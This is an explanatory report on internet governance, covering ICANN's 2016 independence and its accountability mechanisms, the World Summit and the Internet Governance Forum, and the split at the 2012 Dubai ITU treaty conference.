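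Raustiala (2023), in *Multistakeholder Regulation and the Future of the Internet*, treats the decision as a puzzle for the theory of international organizations, because governments that delegate power normally keep the ability to take it back, and the US gave that ability up for good. He explains this as a strategy to keep the naming system away from the ITU and from governments that wanted more censorship. On this view, the US preferred a body that no government controlled to the risk of one controlled by many. The condition about intergovernmental organizations fits his explanation well, though the anger over Snowden probably determined the timing.

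Designing a replacement took two and a half years because the contract had also kept ICANN's board in check. If the board behaved badly enough, the US could give the IANA work to someone else. One group of volunteers planned to move that work to an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers, and arranged that the name, address and protocol communities could each take their part of it elsewhere. Another group worked on how to hold the board accountable. It first wanted to make the community the legal "member" of the corporation, which under California law would have given the community broad rights over how ICANN was run. The board resisted, and the group settled for the weaker status of "designator," which gave the community a legal right to appoint and remove directors. The group wrote the community's other powers into the bylaws.

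Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans in Congress argued that the Obama administration was about to expose the internet to China, Russia and Iran. The administration replied that an independent ICANN, with its support across the internet community, would be a better defense against those governments than a US contract they could call unfair. Congress used spending bills to delay the transfer, but Cruz failed to get a further ban passed in September 2016. Four state attorneys general then sued in Texas, arguing among other things that the government was giving away federal property without the approval of Congress. A judge turned them down on the afternoon of September 30, according to Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector*. The contract expired at midnight, and ICANN became independent on October 1, 2016.

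Mueller gives the story a "moderately happy ending" in his book on ICANN's independence, according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. He cites ICANN's refusal to remove Russian domains after the invasion of Ukraine as evidence of its neutrality. He also says problems remain, including ICANN's slow policymaking and its location under US jurisdiction. ICANN stayed under US jurisdiction after the contract ended because it is still a California corporation and has to obey American courts.

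### Has the community used its powers?

The designator, called the Empowered Community, has five participants, which represent generic domains, country-code domains, address registries, ordinary users and governments. ICANN (2026) told a meeting that these groups can use it to enforce their powers under California law. They can remove directors or recall the whole board, reject budgets and ordinary bylaw changes, and take the board to independent review at ICANN's expense. Changes to "fundamental" bylaws, including those on accountability, need their approval. The governments' committee has no vote when the others challenge a board decision based on its consensus advice.

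So far, the community has mostly approved proposed changes. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* describes a 2017 discussion among its participants about moving complaints about the board from one board committee to another. In July 2026 the community agreed to changes in the oversight of the IANA naming functions, according to Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026). When the board changed the rules for its nominating committee in 2023, nobody petitioned to object, as Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2023) recorded.

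The only attempt to reject an ICANN board decision in 2026 failed early. ICANN's bylaws require periodic reviews of its performance, and in May the board voted to pause some of them while a working group redesigned the system. CADE's *ICANN Board approves funding changes and review reform measures* lists overlapping reviews and the burden on volunteers among the reasons. At-Large, the committee for ordinary users, petitioned against the pause because it feared more delay to reviews that were already late, according to Number Resource Organization's *Notice to the RIR Community*. The petition needed the support of one other participant to reach a public forum, and a final rejection would have required three in all. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* reports that the address registries declined to back it because their members had sent in no support, and that no other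 participant backed it by the deadline.

The community had more success in 2024, without a formal vote. ICANN didn't want money from its $220 million grant program spent on legal fights with unsuccessful applicants, so the board proposed a bylaw that would exclude grants from ICANN's review procedures. The text would also have made it easier to exclude other programs later. Every group except At-Large objected, according to Domain Incite's *web could be a huge payday for Verisign* and the site's earlier reports. The board member Becky Burr conceded in May that the proposal was "not going to pass the Empowered Community," and the board replaced it with a version limited to grants. In January 2025 the community approved a change to the same article of the bylaws (Wheeler, 2025, *Empowered Community Approval Notice*).

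The board gave way before anyone used the veto over fundamental bylaws, which is fairly good evidence that the veto works. The power to reject ordinary decisions looks weaker, because several groups with different interests must agree on an objection within a few weeks, and most of their members are volunteers or have other jobs.

### What independent review can and cannot do

A company or person with a complaint about ICANN usually starts with a request for reconsideration, which ICANN's own board decides. The board has dismissed almost all of the dozens filed. In one case described in ICANN's *Briefing Materials 1* (2026), a domain holder objected to how ICANN had handled a complaint about a registrar's renewal notices, and a board committee recommended that the full board refuse the request.

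The next step is the Independent Review Process, in which arbitrators from outside ICANN decide whether it broke its own articles or bylaws, not whether its decision was wise. Claimants must show that ICANN's action or inaction harmed them. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution, an arbitration service, runs the case, normally with three panelists. By September 2024, claimants had filed more than 20 cases in 16 years, and Domain Incite described ICANN's win-to-loss ratio as "not great." That month, ICANN named 12 people to the standing pool of trained panelists it had promised for more than a decade. One was African and the rest were European or North American.

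Claimants who win have often gotten less than they wanted, as happened to Namecheap, a large registrar. In 2019 ICANN renewed the contracts for .org and .info without the old 10% limit on annual price increases, despite receiving more than 3,200 comments on .org alone, many of them hostile. Namecheap challenged the decision and largely won in December 2022. The panel ruled that lifting the caps was a policy choice that the board should have made openly and by formal vote, and that ICANN had left it to staff. But the panel said it had no power to restore the caps. BTW Media explains that amending the contracts normally requires both ICANN and the registry to sign, and Namecheap was not a party to either contract.

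ICANN hired an economist and considered the question again, and in November 2024 the board voted to leave prices uncapped. By then, Namecheap (2024) had filed a second case, arguing that ICANN had never remedied the breaches. ICANN (2024) answered that it had considered the ruling carefully and acted on it. A California court confirmed the panel's award in 2025 but refused to order talks on price caps, because the panel had only recommended that ICANN consider them, and ICANN had done so. Namecheap dropped its second case that November. Since 2019, the company that runs .info has raised its price from $10.84 to $19, while the nonprofit that runs .org has not raised its price.

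The dispute over .web took even longer. In 2016 a little-known company won the auction for it with a bid of $135 million, which Verisign had secretly financed. The runner-up, Afilias, went to independent review. In May 2021 both Afilias and Verisign welcomed the panel's decision, which found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by treating Afilias unfairly but refused to cancel the auction or give Afilias .web. The dispute went back to ICANN and then into another review, until the companies settled on confidential terms. Verisign got .web into the root in 2026, and Domain Incite suspects that Verisign paid its rival to drop the dispute.

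Sophia Bekele, whose company DotConnectAfrica won the 2015 ruling on .africa, thinks these cases discredit ICANN as a model for AI governance. In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (CircleID, early 2026), she argues that the system denies even winning claimants a real remedy. Her company never got .africa, which went to an applicant with the African Union's support. She says a California court kept her evidence of staff misconduct from going to trial because her lawyers had told the review panel that the company could not bring its claims anywhere else. She also cites an applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp that won its case and $235,000 in fees but did not get the domains.

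Bekele's evidence is uneven. She describes a .persiangulf case that ended because the claimant, a company in Bahrain, had not legally existed since 2018. Those details match a different case, over .gcc, which a panelist dismissed in February 2025, as Murphy (2025) reported in *ICANN wins IRP because complainant literally doesn’t exist*. That case is a poor example of a winner left without a remedy, though the claimant, GCCIX (2025), appealed and complained that the panel had never considered the merits. Bekele also counts .amazon among the failures, but the claimant won that case and got its domain. Charles Mok, the researcher she was answering, replied that he had never meant to offer ICANN as a model for AI. He accepted that civil society's part in ICANN was imperfect, but said it had at least been included from the start, which he did not think was true of AI governance.

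Even so, Bekele is right that a finding against ICANN often changes little. The .amazon case seems to have turned out differently because the board could correct its mistake by reversing its own decision. Restoring the price caps would have required a registry's consent, and reopening .web would have meant taking the domain from a company that had paid $135 million for it. If panels could order such changes, claimants would have a real remedy, but three arbitrators could then set prices and hand out domains, which ICANN's bylaws leave to the board and the community.

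## What did the World Summit settle, and what has the Internet Governance Forum done since?

A company can ask arbitrators to review an ICANN decision that goes against it. In the early 2000s, governments that objected to US control of the root zone had no comparable procedure, so they took their complaint to the United Nations. More than three years of talks produced a text that each side could interpret in its own way and the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make decisions.

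### One government and the root zone

UN members had planned the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) mainly to help poor countries get online. But once preparatory talks began in 2002, some governments, including those of Brazil, China and South Africa, wanted to discuss who ran the internet. They argued that an intergovernmental body should set public policy for a worldwide network. The United States, most of Europe, and the companies and engineers already running the network disagreed. When the summit first met, in Geneva in December 2003, governments could not even agree on what "internet governance" meant. They asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a group to study the question before the second meeting, in Tunis.

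The complaint was mostly about the US's power over the root zone, which included every country's own domain, rather than how the US had used that power. The US was not known to have deleted a country's domain for political reasons.

In the summer of 2005, a dispute over .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, gave critics of American oversight of ICANN a useful example. ICANN's board had agreed in June to start contract talks for the domain. Conservative American groups organized thousands of letters against it, and in August the Commerce Department asked the board to wait, which it did. Other governments also disliked .xxx, and the chair of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee asked for a delay too, but the United States was the only government whose approval was needed to add the domain to the root zone.

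### Four models and an American reply

The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part as individuals and on an equal footing. The US government stayed out to avoid having to agree to the final report, according to Intellectual Property Watch, a Geneva news service.

The group put "unilateral control by the United States Government" of the root zone at the top of its list of urgent problems. It agreed that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role" in internet governance, and it recommended a forum where anyone could raise any internet policy issue. It offered four models for who should take over from the US but did not settle on one.

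| Model | Who would oversee the root zone and ICANN | Place of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Global Internet Council | A council of governments anchored in the UN, which takes over the US role | Advisers |
| 2. No new overseer | No new body; perhaps a stronger Governmental Advisory Committee at ICANN | Equals in the forum |
| 3. International Internet Council | A council in which governments lead, mainly on ICANN and IANA matters | Advisers |
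| 4. Three linked bodies | A committee that answers to a government-led policy council | Observers on the council; companies lead a reformed ICANN; equals in a forum |

The Global Internet Council was the most centralized of these. Besides overseeing changes to the root zone, it would have made policy on spam, privacy and cybercrime where no other intergovernmental organization fully covered them, helped governments negotiate treaties, and run arbitrations. The three-body plan also gave governments the final say on policy, but it assigned policy, technical management and open discussion to separate bodies. Intellectual Property Watch reported that all four models required more government involvement. That overstates the second model, under which a stronger advisory committee only "may be necessary."

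The US had answered before the report came out. On June 30, 2005, two weeks after the group's last meeting, the Commerce Department published NTIA's one-page *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005). The US said it would "maintain its historic role" in authorizing changes to the root zone. It accepted that governments had legitimate concerns about their own country-code domains and offered to work on those concerns. It backed ICANN as the technical manager and argued that internet governance was too broad for any one venue. The statement gave no date for withdrawal, although the original deadline had passed almost five years earlier.

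### The bargain in Tunis

The European Union had generally sided with the US, but it changed position at the end of September 2005, at the last big preparatory meeting in Geneva. Britain, speaking for the EU, proposed a "new cooperation model" in which governments would agree on principles for matters such as allocating address blocks and changing the root zone. Existing organizations would continue the daily work. The plan did not create a council or name a body to write the principles, but it left the US without its most important allies. David Gross, the head of the American delegation, called the EU's move a profound change. In early November, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the secretary of commerce wrote to the British foreign secretary to ask the EU to reconsider.

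Negotiators settled the question in the three days before the summit opened. Masood Khan, a Pakistani ambassador, chaired seven full sessions between November 13 and 15. Nine delegations and regional groups had filed competing proposals for one section of the text, according to the WSIS record of the talks. Companies and civil society groups could speak in nearly every session, but governments did the negotiating. The United Nations counted more than 6,200 people from nongovernmental organizations at the Tunis summit.

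Under the deal, the US kept its role in the root zone. Its opponents got a declaration that all governments should have an equal role, a promise of "enhanced cooperation", and the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The declaration did not change how the root zone worked. In July 2008, when ICANN was discussing how to end one of its agreements with the US government, NTIA said that oversight of the root was a separate matter and that it would keep that role (Intellectual Property Watch, *US Will Not Give Up Oversight Of Internet Domain Name Root Zone*, 2008). The US gave up the role in 2016, for reasons that had little to do with Tunis.

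### What the Tunis Agenda promises

The internet chapter of WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually called the Tunis Agenda, has more than 50 numbered paragraphs, and governments and activists still argue about five or six of them.

In paragraph 34, governments adopted the working group's definition of internet governance word for word. Its most disputed words are "in their respective roles." The dispute is over the roles that governments set out in paragraph 35, not the principle that ministries and software companies should do different things. Paragraph 35 says that policy authority over public issues is "the sovereign right of States." Companies have "an important role" in technical and economic matters, and civil society has an important role "especially at community level." Intergovernmental organizations help to coordinate policy, and international organizations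 help to develop technical standards. The engineers who run the internet are not on this list, although governments thanked them in the next paragraph.

Paragraph 35 is hard to apply because many decisions are both technical and political. ICANN's trademark rules, for example, are terms in private contracts, but they also settle disputes between people in different countries. Mueller's group, the Internet Governance Project, argues that nobody could have kept the roles apart in practice, and the trademark rules are good evidence for that.

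In paragraph 55 of the Tunis Agenda, governments recognized that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively," with the private sector leading day-to-day operations. In paragraph 60, they recognized that current mechanisms did not adequately address many international policy issues. Both statements can be true, but diplomats will quote one or the other depending on whether they want to keep the system or change it.

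Paragraph 69 introduces enhanced cooperation, which is meant to enable governments, "on an equal footing," to carry out their responsibilities in international internet policy. It excludes "day-to-day technical and operational matters," but only those that "do not impact" on international public policy. Adding .amazon to the root zone, for example, was a clerical task, but on a strict reading enhanced cooperation would have covered it because Brazil and Peru objected on policy grounds.

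Governments also left the institutional arrangements vague. In paragraph 70, which is close to what the EU had asked for, they called for globally applicable principles on managing critical internet resources. They asked the Secretary-General to start the process by the end of March 2006 and told the "relevant organizations" to begin work and report every year on their progress. They did not say which organizations were relevant or whether there would be a new one. The US could therefore argue that ICANN and its advisory committee were already cooperating, while other governments waited for an intergovernmental process to begin.

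Two UN working groups tried to agree on what "enhanced cooperation" meant, the second between 2016 and 2018, but both failed. The UN General Assembly nevertheless endorsed the phrase again in 2025.

After Tunis, the American delegation could point to paragraph 55, an IGF with no powers, and continued US control of the root zone. Its opponents could point to paragraph 35, the statement in paragraph 68 that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility," and a paragraph saying that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain. The EU had its principles, at least on paper, and civil society groups had a forum they could attend as equals.

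The US came out ahead in the short run, because a deadlock left everything as it was. The other side gained only wording, but it proved useful seven years later, when delegates at the ITU's treaty conference in Dubai cited paragraph 35 in a resolution that helped to split the meeting.

### How the IGF works

The Secretary-General convened the IGF for the first time in Athens in 2006, and it has met every year since. Meetings usually last a week, and anyone can attend for free, in person or online. The 2025 meeting, in Lillestrøm, Norway, had more than 9,000 participants and over 260 sessions, according to the IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026).

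A Multistakeholder Advisory Group of 40 people plans the program. The Secretary-General appoints them from governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities, and replaces a third of them each year. The group chooses the main sessions, but most of the program consists of workshops that participants propose and run. Since 2022 the IGF has also had a Leadership Panel, which is supposed to take its ideas to organizations that can act on them. A small secretariat in Geneva does the administrative work.

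Between meetings, volunteers run 32 "dynamic coalitions" on subjects such as child safety and access for people with disabilities. Other volunteers have written up good practice on spam, cybersecurity and internet exchange points. As of February 2026, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) also counted more than 178 national, regional and youth forums, which are independent of the IGF but follow its principles.

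An IGF meeting ends with a summary from the chair and, since 2017, a set of "messages" drawn from the discussions, but no resolution. In the Tunis Agenda, governments allowed the IGF to make recommendations "where appropriate" but agreed that it would be "non-binding" and have no oversight function.

Even without that restriction, the IGF would have trouble deciding anything. Anyone can register, so it is unclear whose agreement would count. The IETF has no members either, but engineers can test whether an objection to a protocol is right, while no such test can show whether a privacy rule strikes the right balance. If the participants did agree on a rule, they would have no way to get anyone to follow it, since the IGF has neither contracts like ICANN's nor a shared protocol that people have a reason to adopt.

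### What it costs, and who pays

The IGF is cheap to run. Its secretariat spent $1.90 million in 2025, including $1.17 million on staff and $377,000 on travel, according to the United Nations' *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026). The host government pays for the meeting. Participants also spend a good deal on flights and hotels, but nobody calculates the total.

Voluntary donations pay for the secretariat. They totaled about $21 million over the 20 years to February 2026, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Status of Donors' Contributions*. Finland had given the most, $2.7 million, followed closely by the European Commission. ICANN had given $1.6 million. The US government gave $700,000, all of it in 2013 and 2014. Google and Microsoft had each given $150,000, very little for companies whose business depends on the internet. The governments of Brazil, China and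 South Africa are not on the list, although Brazil has hosted two meetings and its Internet Steering Committee has donated $250,000. The governments that most wanted the UN to be in charge of the internet have mostly left Europeans and technical organizations to fund the one UN body the summit created for internet governance.

### What can be traced to it

The IGF says it has "shaped decisions taken throughout the world," but does not name one in its description's section on impact. This may be partly because influence through conversation is hard to document. An official who hears about an exchange point at a workshop and sets one up at home three years later is unlikely to cite the workshop. But after 20 annual meetings, a few well-documented cases would be more persuasive than a general claim.

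The IGF's clearest results are the national and regional forums that now meet in a majority of UN member states. Many of them would probably not exist without the IGF as a model. In some countries, they may be the only regular meetings where officials, network operators and activists discuss internet policy together.

The IGF also gave nongovernmental groups a way into the UN's negotiations in 2025. The two ambassadors who ran the summit's 20-year review set up a sounding board of nongovernmental members of the IGF's advisory group and Leadership Panel. The board collected views from companies, engineers and civil society and passed them to the negotiators. No standing group of this kind existed at the time of the Tunis negotiations.

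Critics argue that the IGF has not settled any of the disputes that led to its creation, and that even its supporters keep asking for more concrete results. Experts the UN convened in New York in April 2026 made 68 recommendations and wanted "more actionable and policy-relevant outputs", according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a survey by DENIC, Germany's domain registry. They also wanted to keep the rule that the IGF does not negotiate.

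### Did talking without deciding keep the peace?

Defenders of the IGF usually argue that it is useful because it cannot make decisions. A government therefore risks little by attending, and has no need to block a subject or send a lawyer to argue over each word. People who would otherwise meet only as opponents in a treaty negotiation can get to know each other's views.

Governments with very different ideas about the internet have hosted the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), including those of Brazil, Egypt, Azerbaijan, Germany, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. The UN General Assembly renewed its mandate in 2010 and 2015. Organizers kept the management of internet names and addresses, the subject that had caused the most trouble in Tunis, off the list of main themes in Athens in 2006. They included it in Rio de Janeiro the next year, and the discussion did no visible harm.

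But governments that wanted more authority over the internet kept seeking it outside the IGF, in the ITU, the two working groups on enhanced cooperation, and the General Assembly. Governments still split at the Dubai conference in December 2012, despite more than six years of IGF meetings, the latest in Baku a month earlier. The IGF also did not settle the dispute over the root zone, which ended only when the US gave up its role.

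The conflict might have been worse without the IGF, but we can't know. The IGF seems to have done more for the companies, engineers and activists who attend than for relations between governments. It made their presence in UN discussions of the internet normal, and a government that wants to exclude them now has to explain why. That may be good value for less than $2 million a year. But the IGF's record is weak evidence that an open forum will get hostile states to agree on a question where they need to.

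### The review of 2025

The UN General Assembly reviewed the summit's results again after 20 years and adopted the outcome, resolution 80/173, without a vote on December 17, 2025. The resolution made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations," with a secretariat at the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. It called for stable funding "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures" but did not appropriate any money. It invited the Secretary-General to submit a funding proposal during the Assembly session that ran until September 2026.

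The role of governments was harder to settle. Some members of the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted a separate forum for governments only, according to the Internet Governance Project. Negotiators rejected that but looked for an alternative to offer. As late as December 13, the UN General Assembly draft included a request for the IGF to work on "a segment" for dialogue among governments, open to all stakeholders. By December 17, the word "segment" had been removed, and the final wording is "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders."

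The difference matters because a segment could have its own agenda and officers, and in time its own negotiated statements. The experts who met in New York were wary of this and recommended against a new government track. They suggested adapting the ministerial sessions that host countries already organize and calling them a "Government Dialogue." DENIC explains the worry that regular government-only meetings could gradually turn the IGF into an intergovernmental organization with a mandate to negotiate, which several governments had been asking for since 2005.

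As in Tunis, people with opposing aims welcomed the result. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society called it "a significant victory" for the multistakeholder model (Rosas (2025), in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*). France's domain registry, Afnic, thought the review had deepened the multistakeholder approach. The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states, said the document "advocates for consolidating a multilateral approach."

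Mueller's Internet Governance Project was more skeptical. In June 2025 it had called for an end to the whole WSIS process, so that the IGF could leave the UN and become an independent institution like ICANN. It argued that the UN had instead absorbed the IGF, and that it was unclear which would change the other. US control over the root zone had been the main grievance in 2005, and the project noted that the resolution does not mention that this control has ended. It also noted that the resolution revives enhanced cooperation despite the failure of the earlier attempts.

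The word "swallowed" overstates how much changed in December 2025. The Secretary-General already convened the IGF and appointed its advisory group, and the same UN department hosted its secretariat. Renewal every few years gave participants some leverage, because the IGF's supporters had to show it was worth keeping, but it also gave leverage to unfriendly governments. Rosas is right that permanence removes that threat. His broader claim of victory is harder to accept, since the resolution also reaffirms the Tunis terms on the authority of states.

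Funding could shift the balance more than the title does. The secretariat relies on voluntary donations, mainly from European governments and technical organizations that like the IGF as it is. If it moved to the UN's regular budget, all member states, including those that wanted a forum for governments only, would negotiate over its money and staff.

### Nairobi

That move had not visibly happened by July 2026. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Trust Fund* page still described the secretariat's activities as dependent on voluntary contributions, and the document for the project's next phase was marked "to be provided." As of early February, Germany was the only donor listed for 2026, with $1.17 million. The IGFSA, an association that raises money for national and regional forums, appealed for more support in June (IGFSA (2026)).

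The IGF still had $3.25 million available at the end of 2025, enough for about 20 months at that year's rate of spending. Its first meeting as a permanent body is due to take place in Nairobi from December 14 to 18, 2026, and the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 schedule* (2026) lists 359 sessions. The Kenyan co-chair of the advisory group had proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence." Some members thought "governing" sounded too much like "government," and others asked whether "intelligence" meant they should invite intelligence agencies. The final theme, "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence," kept both words.

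The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the year before, with almost 19% fewer staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Muhammad Shabbir's *The First Casualty*, published by CircleID two weeks before the Nairobi meeting, warned that services for people with disabilities are among the first to be cut. Early in 2026 the UN's Geneva office moved to withdraw captioning and sign language from sessions of two human rights bodies, one of them the committee on disability rights, and restored the funding only after protests. For now, the donations that the General Assembly wanted to supplement with more stable funding are probably safer than money from the UN's budget.

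## Why did the 2012 treaty conference in Dubai split?

Governments that wanted more authority over the internet got another chance in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). Unlike the Tunis Agenda, which was only a political commitment, the ITRs bind the countries that accept them. After two weeks of talks, 89 countries signed the new text and 55 did not, even though negotiators had removed every explicit mention of the internet from the treaty.

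### A treaty for telephone monopolies

The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) descend from agreements that European governments made in the 19th century to connect their national telegraph networks. Governments later made similar treaties for the telephone, and they merged the two sets of rules in Melbourne in 1988. At the time, a state-owned monopoly still carried international calls in most countries, and hardly anyone had an international internet connection.

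For many poor countries, the most valuable part of the treaty was the accounting rate system, under which the phone company where a call began paid the company that completed it, at a rate the two had agreed on. Pepper and Sharp, two employees of the network equipment maker Cisco who wrote a detailed account of the Dubai conference, explain that rich countries made more calls to poor countries than they received from them, and that the rates were often far above cost. The payments therefore worked as a subsidy in hard currency.

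Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies set a rate of $1 a minute and split it evenly, so that each pays the other 50 cents for every minute its own customers call. Callers in the rich country use 10 million minutes and callers in the poor country use 4 million. The poor country's company receives $5 million and pays out $2 million, which leaves it $3 million. Completing the incoming calls, at 10 cents a minute, costs it only $1 million. If the rate drops to 20 cents, the same calls leave it $600,000 after it pays the other company.

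By 2012 this income had been shrinking for about 15 years. The US Federal Communications Commission opted out of the accounting rate system in 1997, and many other countries followed. Phone companies also routed calls through third countries with lower rates, and some callers switched to internet services that bypassed the system.

The 1988 treaty also let operators make "special arrangements" outside its rules, so companies could exchange internet traffic across borders on whatever commercial terms they liked. Pepper and Sharp credit this exception with the physical links that the international internet needed to grow.

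### What governments asked for

The conference's rules required it to consider whatever member states submitted, and they submitted 1,275 proposals, according to the ITU's *New global telecoms treaty agreed in Dubai* (2012). Some of these would have defined the word "internet" in the treaty and given each state the right to regulate its "national segment," although the ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, said that the conference was not about the internet. At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq and Sudan announced a joint draft that would give states the right to manage internet names, numbers and addresses, which ICANN and the regional registries were already managing.

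| Proposal | Fate | What delegates agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Define the internet in the treaty; let states regulate a "national segment" | Dropped; other internet language moved to a resolution | Resolution 3, which is not binding |
| Give states rights over internet names and addresses | Dropped | Clauses on caller ID and the misuse of telephone numbers |
| Let networks charge internet services for better delivery | Dropped | No new rules on quality, except for mobile roaming |
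| Detailed rules on payments between networks | Moved to a resolution | Resolution 5, with a study of charges, fraud and disputes |
| Cybersecurity and information security | Softened | States try to keep networks secure and robust |
| Spam | Softened | States try to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" |
| State control over the routes that traffic takes | Dropped | Operators choose the routes |
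| Traffic exchange points | Adopted | States encourage regional exchange points; no mention of the internet |
| A state's access to websites | Adopted in a broader form, by vote | States have a right of access to international telecommunication services |

The proposals on charges came closest to replacing the lost telephone income. Some would have let network operators charge the companies that send video, calls and other services over their lines. This resembled the accounting rate system, with internet companies paying instead of callers. Separate draft clauses dealt with payments for international traffic. Some countries thought these clauses too detailed for a treaty of general principles, and one warned that they could distort the market. Delegates agreed to delete them and write Resolution 5 instead, according to the ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed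 the updated International*. In practice, the resolution gave the countries that wanted a new source of income a study group, and it invites governments to promote commercial agreements between operators and "providers of international services," which may or may not include internet companies.

African delegates said that spam was taking up a large share of their international bandwidth. Other governments replied that nobody can identify spam without looking at a message's content, so a treaty clause on spam would make it respectable for governments to filter content. Negotiators took out the word "spam" and added a sentence near the start saying that the treaty does not deal with the content of telecommunications. Neither side was very happy with this. Read literally, the remaining clause, on bulk messages, could apply to a tsunami warning sent to every phone in a country. Pepper and Sharp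 also found it unclear how a government could act on that clause and still respect the sentence about content.

The clause on exchange points was similarly ambiguous. Its sponsors were thinking of internet exchange points, but the treaty encourages states to create favorable conditions for "telecommunication traffic exchange points." A government could cite the clause when helping to build an exchange or when regulating one.

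### The last two days

On Wednesday, December 12, delegates were still arguing about network security, bulk messages and which companies the treaty should cover. They had the outline of a deal to keep the word "internet" out of the treaty and give the governments that wanted it there a resolution instead.

Russia had proposed the text of that resolution, Resolution 3. In it, the conference instructed Touré to help the ITU play "an active and constructive role" in developing the multistakeholder model "as expressed in" paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, which reserves policy authority for states. Several countries also asked, without success, for a reference to paragraph 55, in which governments had recognized that the existing arrangements worked. The resolution does support the participation of "all other stakeholders" in the ITU's work on the subject, which was more than the ITU usually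 offered non-member organizations.

At about 1:30 on Thursday morning, the chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a "sense of the room." Delegates held up their nameplates, and he declared that a majority had adopted the resolution. The United States and several European countries had just spoken against it, and New Zealand, Sweden and Spain then registered reservations. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, had said that the US had not come to Dubai expecting to discuss the internet. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and Touré had said it would do so here, according to Ermert's (2012) report from the conference, *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*.

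Observers disagreed about whether the session had included a vote. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, said the chair, Al Ghanim, had called an unexpected vote. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech group whose account IFEX (2012) published, wrote that he had passed the resolution without a vote. Either way, the delegates had not reached consensus. Al Ghanim used the nameplates to end the discussion, whereas an IETF chair who asks for a hum is supposed to use it to guide the discussion.

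On Thursday evening he presented a package of compromise texts on all the unresolved issues. To reassure governments worried about censorship, it included the sentence excluding content and a commitment in the preamble to carry out the treaty in a way that respects human rights obligations. In exchange, those governments would have to accept the clauses on security and bulk messages, and Resolution 3.

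The sentence on human rights started a new argument. Some delegations said it was incomplete unless the treaty also recognized every member state's right to use international networks and services. This demand grew out of a proposal on access to websites that Sudan and Cuba had aimed at American and European sanctions. Opponents objected that human rights belong to individuals, not states, and that a telecommunications conference was the wrong place to invent new ones. It was also unclear which services a state would have a right to, or who would have to provide them. Al Ghanim and Touré both tried several times to talk the sponsors out of the idea.

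After a long debate, the Iranian delegate raised a point of order and asked delegates to vote on the clause. It was the conference's only official vote, and the clause passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. Al Ghanim declared the treaty approved. The United States then said it would not sign, and the United Kingdom, Sweden and others said the same.

The signing took place the next day, December 14. The ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (Dubai, 2012)* records 151 participating countries and 89 signatures. Ermert reported that 144 delegations were entitled to sign, so 55 chose not to, and the other seven countries could not. Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states led the signers, most of which were emerging economies. The countries that declined included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and most of Europe, but also Kenya, Colombia and Costa Rica.

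### What caused the split

Pepper and Sharp blame the split on the access clause more than on any other disagreement. The clause came so late that delegations had no time to consult their governments, and Pepper and Sharp think many countries that might have signed the treaty chose not to because of it.

The vote count gives this some support. Only 33 countries voted against the clause but 55 declined to sign the treaty, so at least 22 of the countries that didn't sign had not voted against the clause. Some of them may have been undecided on Thursday night and followed their allies on Friday, but they may also have had other objections, so the count doesn't prove much.

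The United States would probably have refused to sign even without the access clause. Ermert wrote before the vote that the slightest implication for the internet would be reason enough for the United States and its European allies to reject the treaty. Resolution 3 had already passed over their objections, and ARTICLE 19 described the access clause as the last of several problems. The most likely explanation is that Resolution 3 and the security and spam clauses led the United States and its closest allies to refuse, and that the access clause and the way it passed led more countries to join them.

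A majority in Dubai could add a clause to the treaty over the objections of 33 governments, but it could not make any of them sign. Any treaty conference that decides by majority vote has this weakness, and it matters most when the minority includes the countries whose companies the treaty is meant to affect.

### Was it a takeover?

The trade association that complained about the nameplates called Resolution 3 an "Internet power grab." ARTICLE 19 wrote that many people saw the treaty itself as an attempt by the ITU and its member states to take over the internet.

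Some governments did want something close to that. The joint draft from Russia, China and the others would have given states a right to manage the addressing system, which would have contradicted the arrangement under which ICANN worked. But these governments lost. Pepper and Sharp found no provision in the final text that explicitly concerned the internet or its governance, covered internet names or addresses, or changed how internet companies do business. Delegates kept the exception for special arrangements almost unchanged, so companies could keep exchanging traffic outside the treaty, even between a country that had signed and one that had not. Pepper and Sharp worked for Cisco, which had no obvious reason to play down a threat to the internet, so their reading is more convincing.

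Even if all 144 countries had signed, ICANN would still have coordinated the root zone under its contract with the US government, and the IETF would still have written the protocols. The ITU would not have gained the power to overrule either of them.

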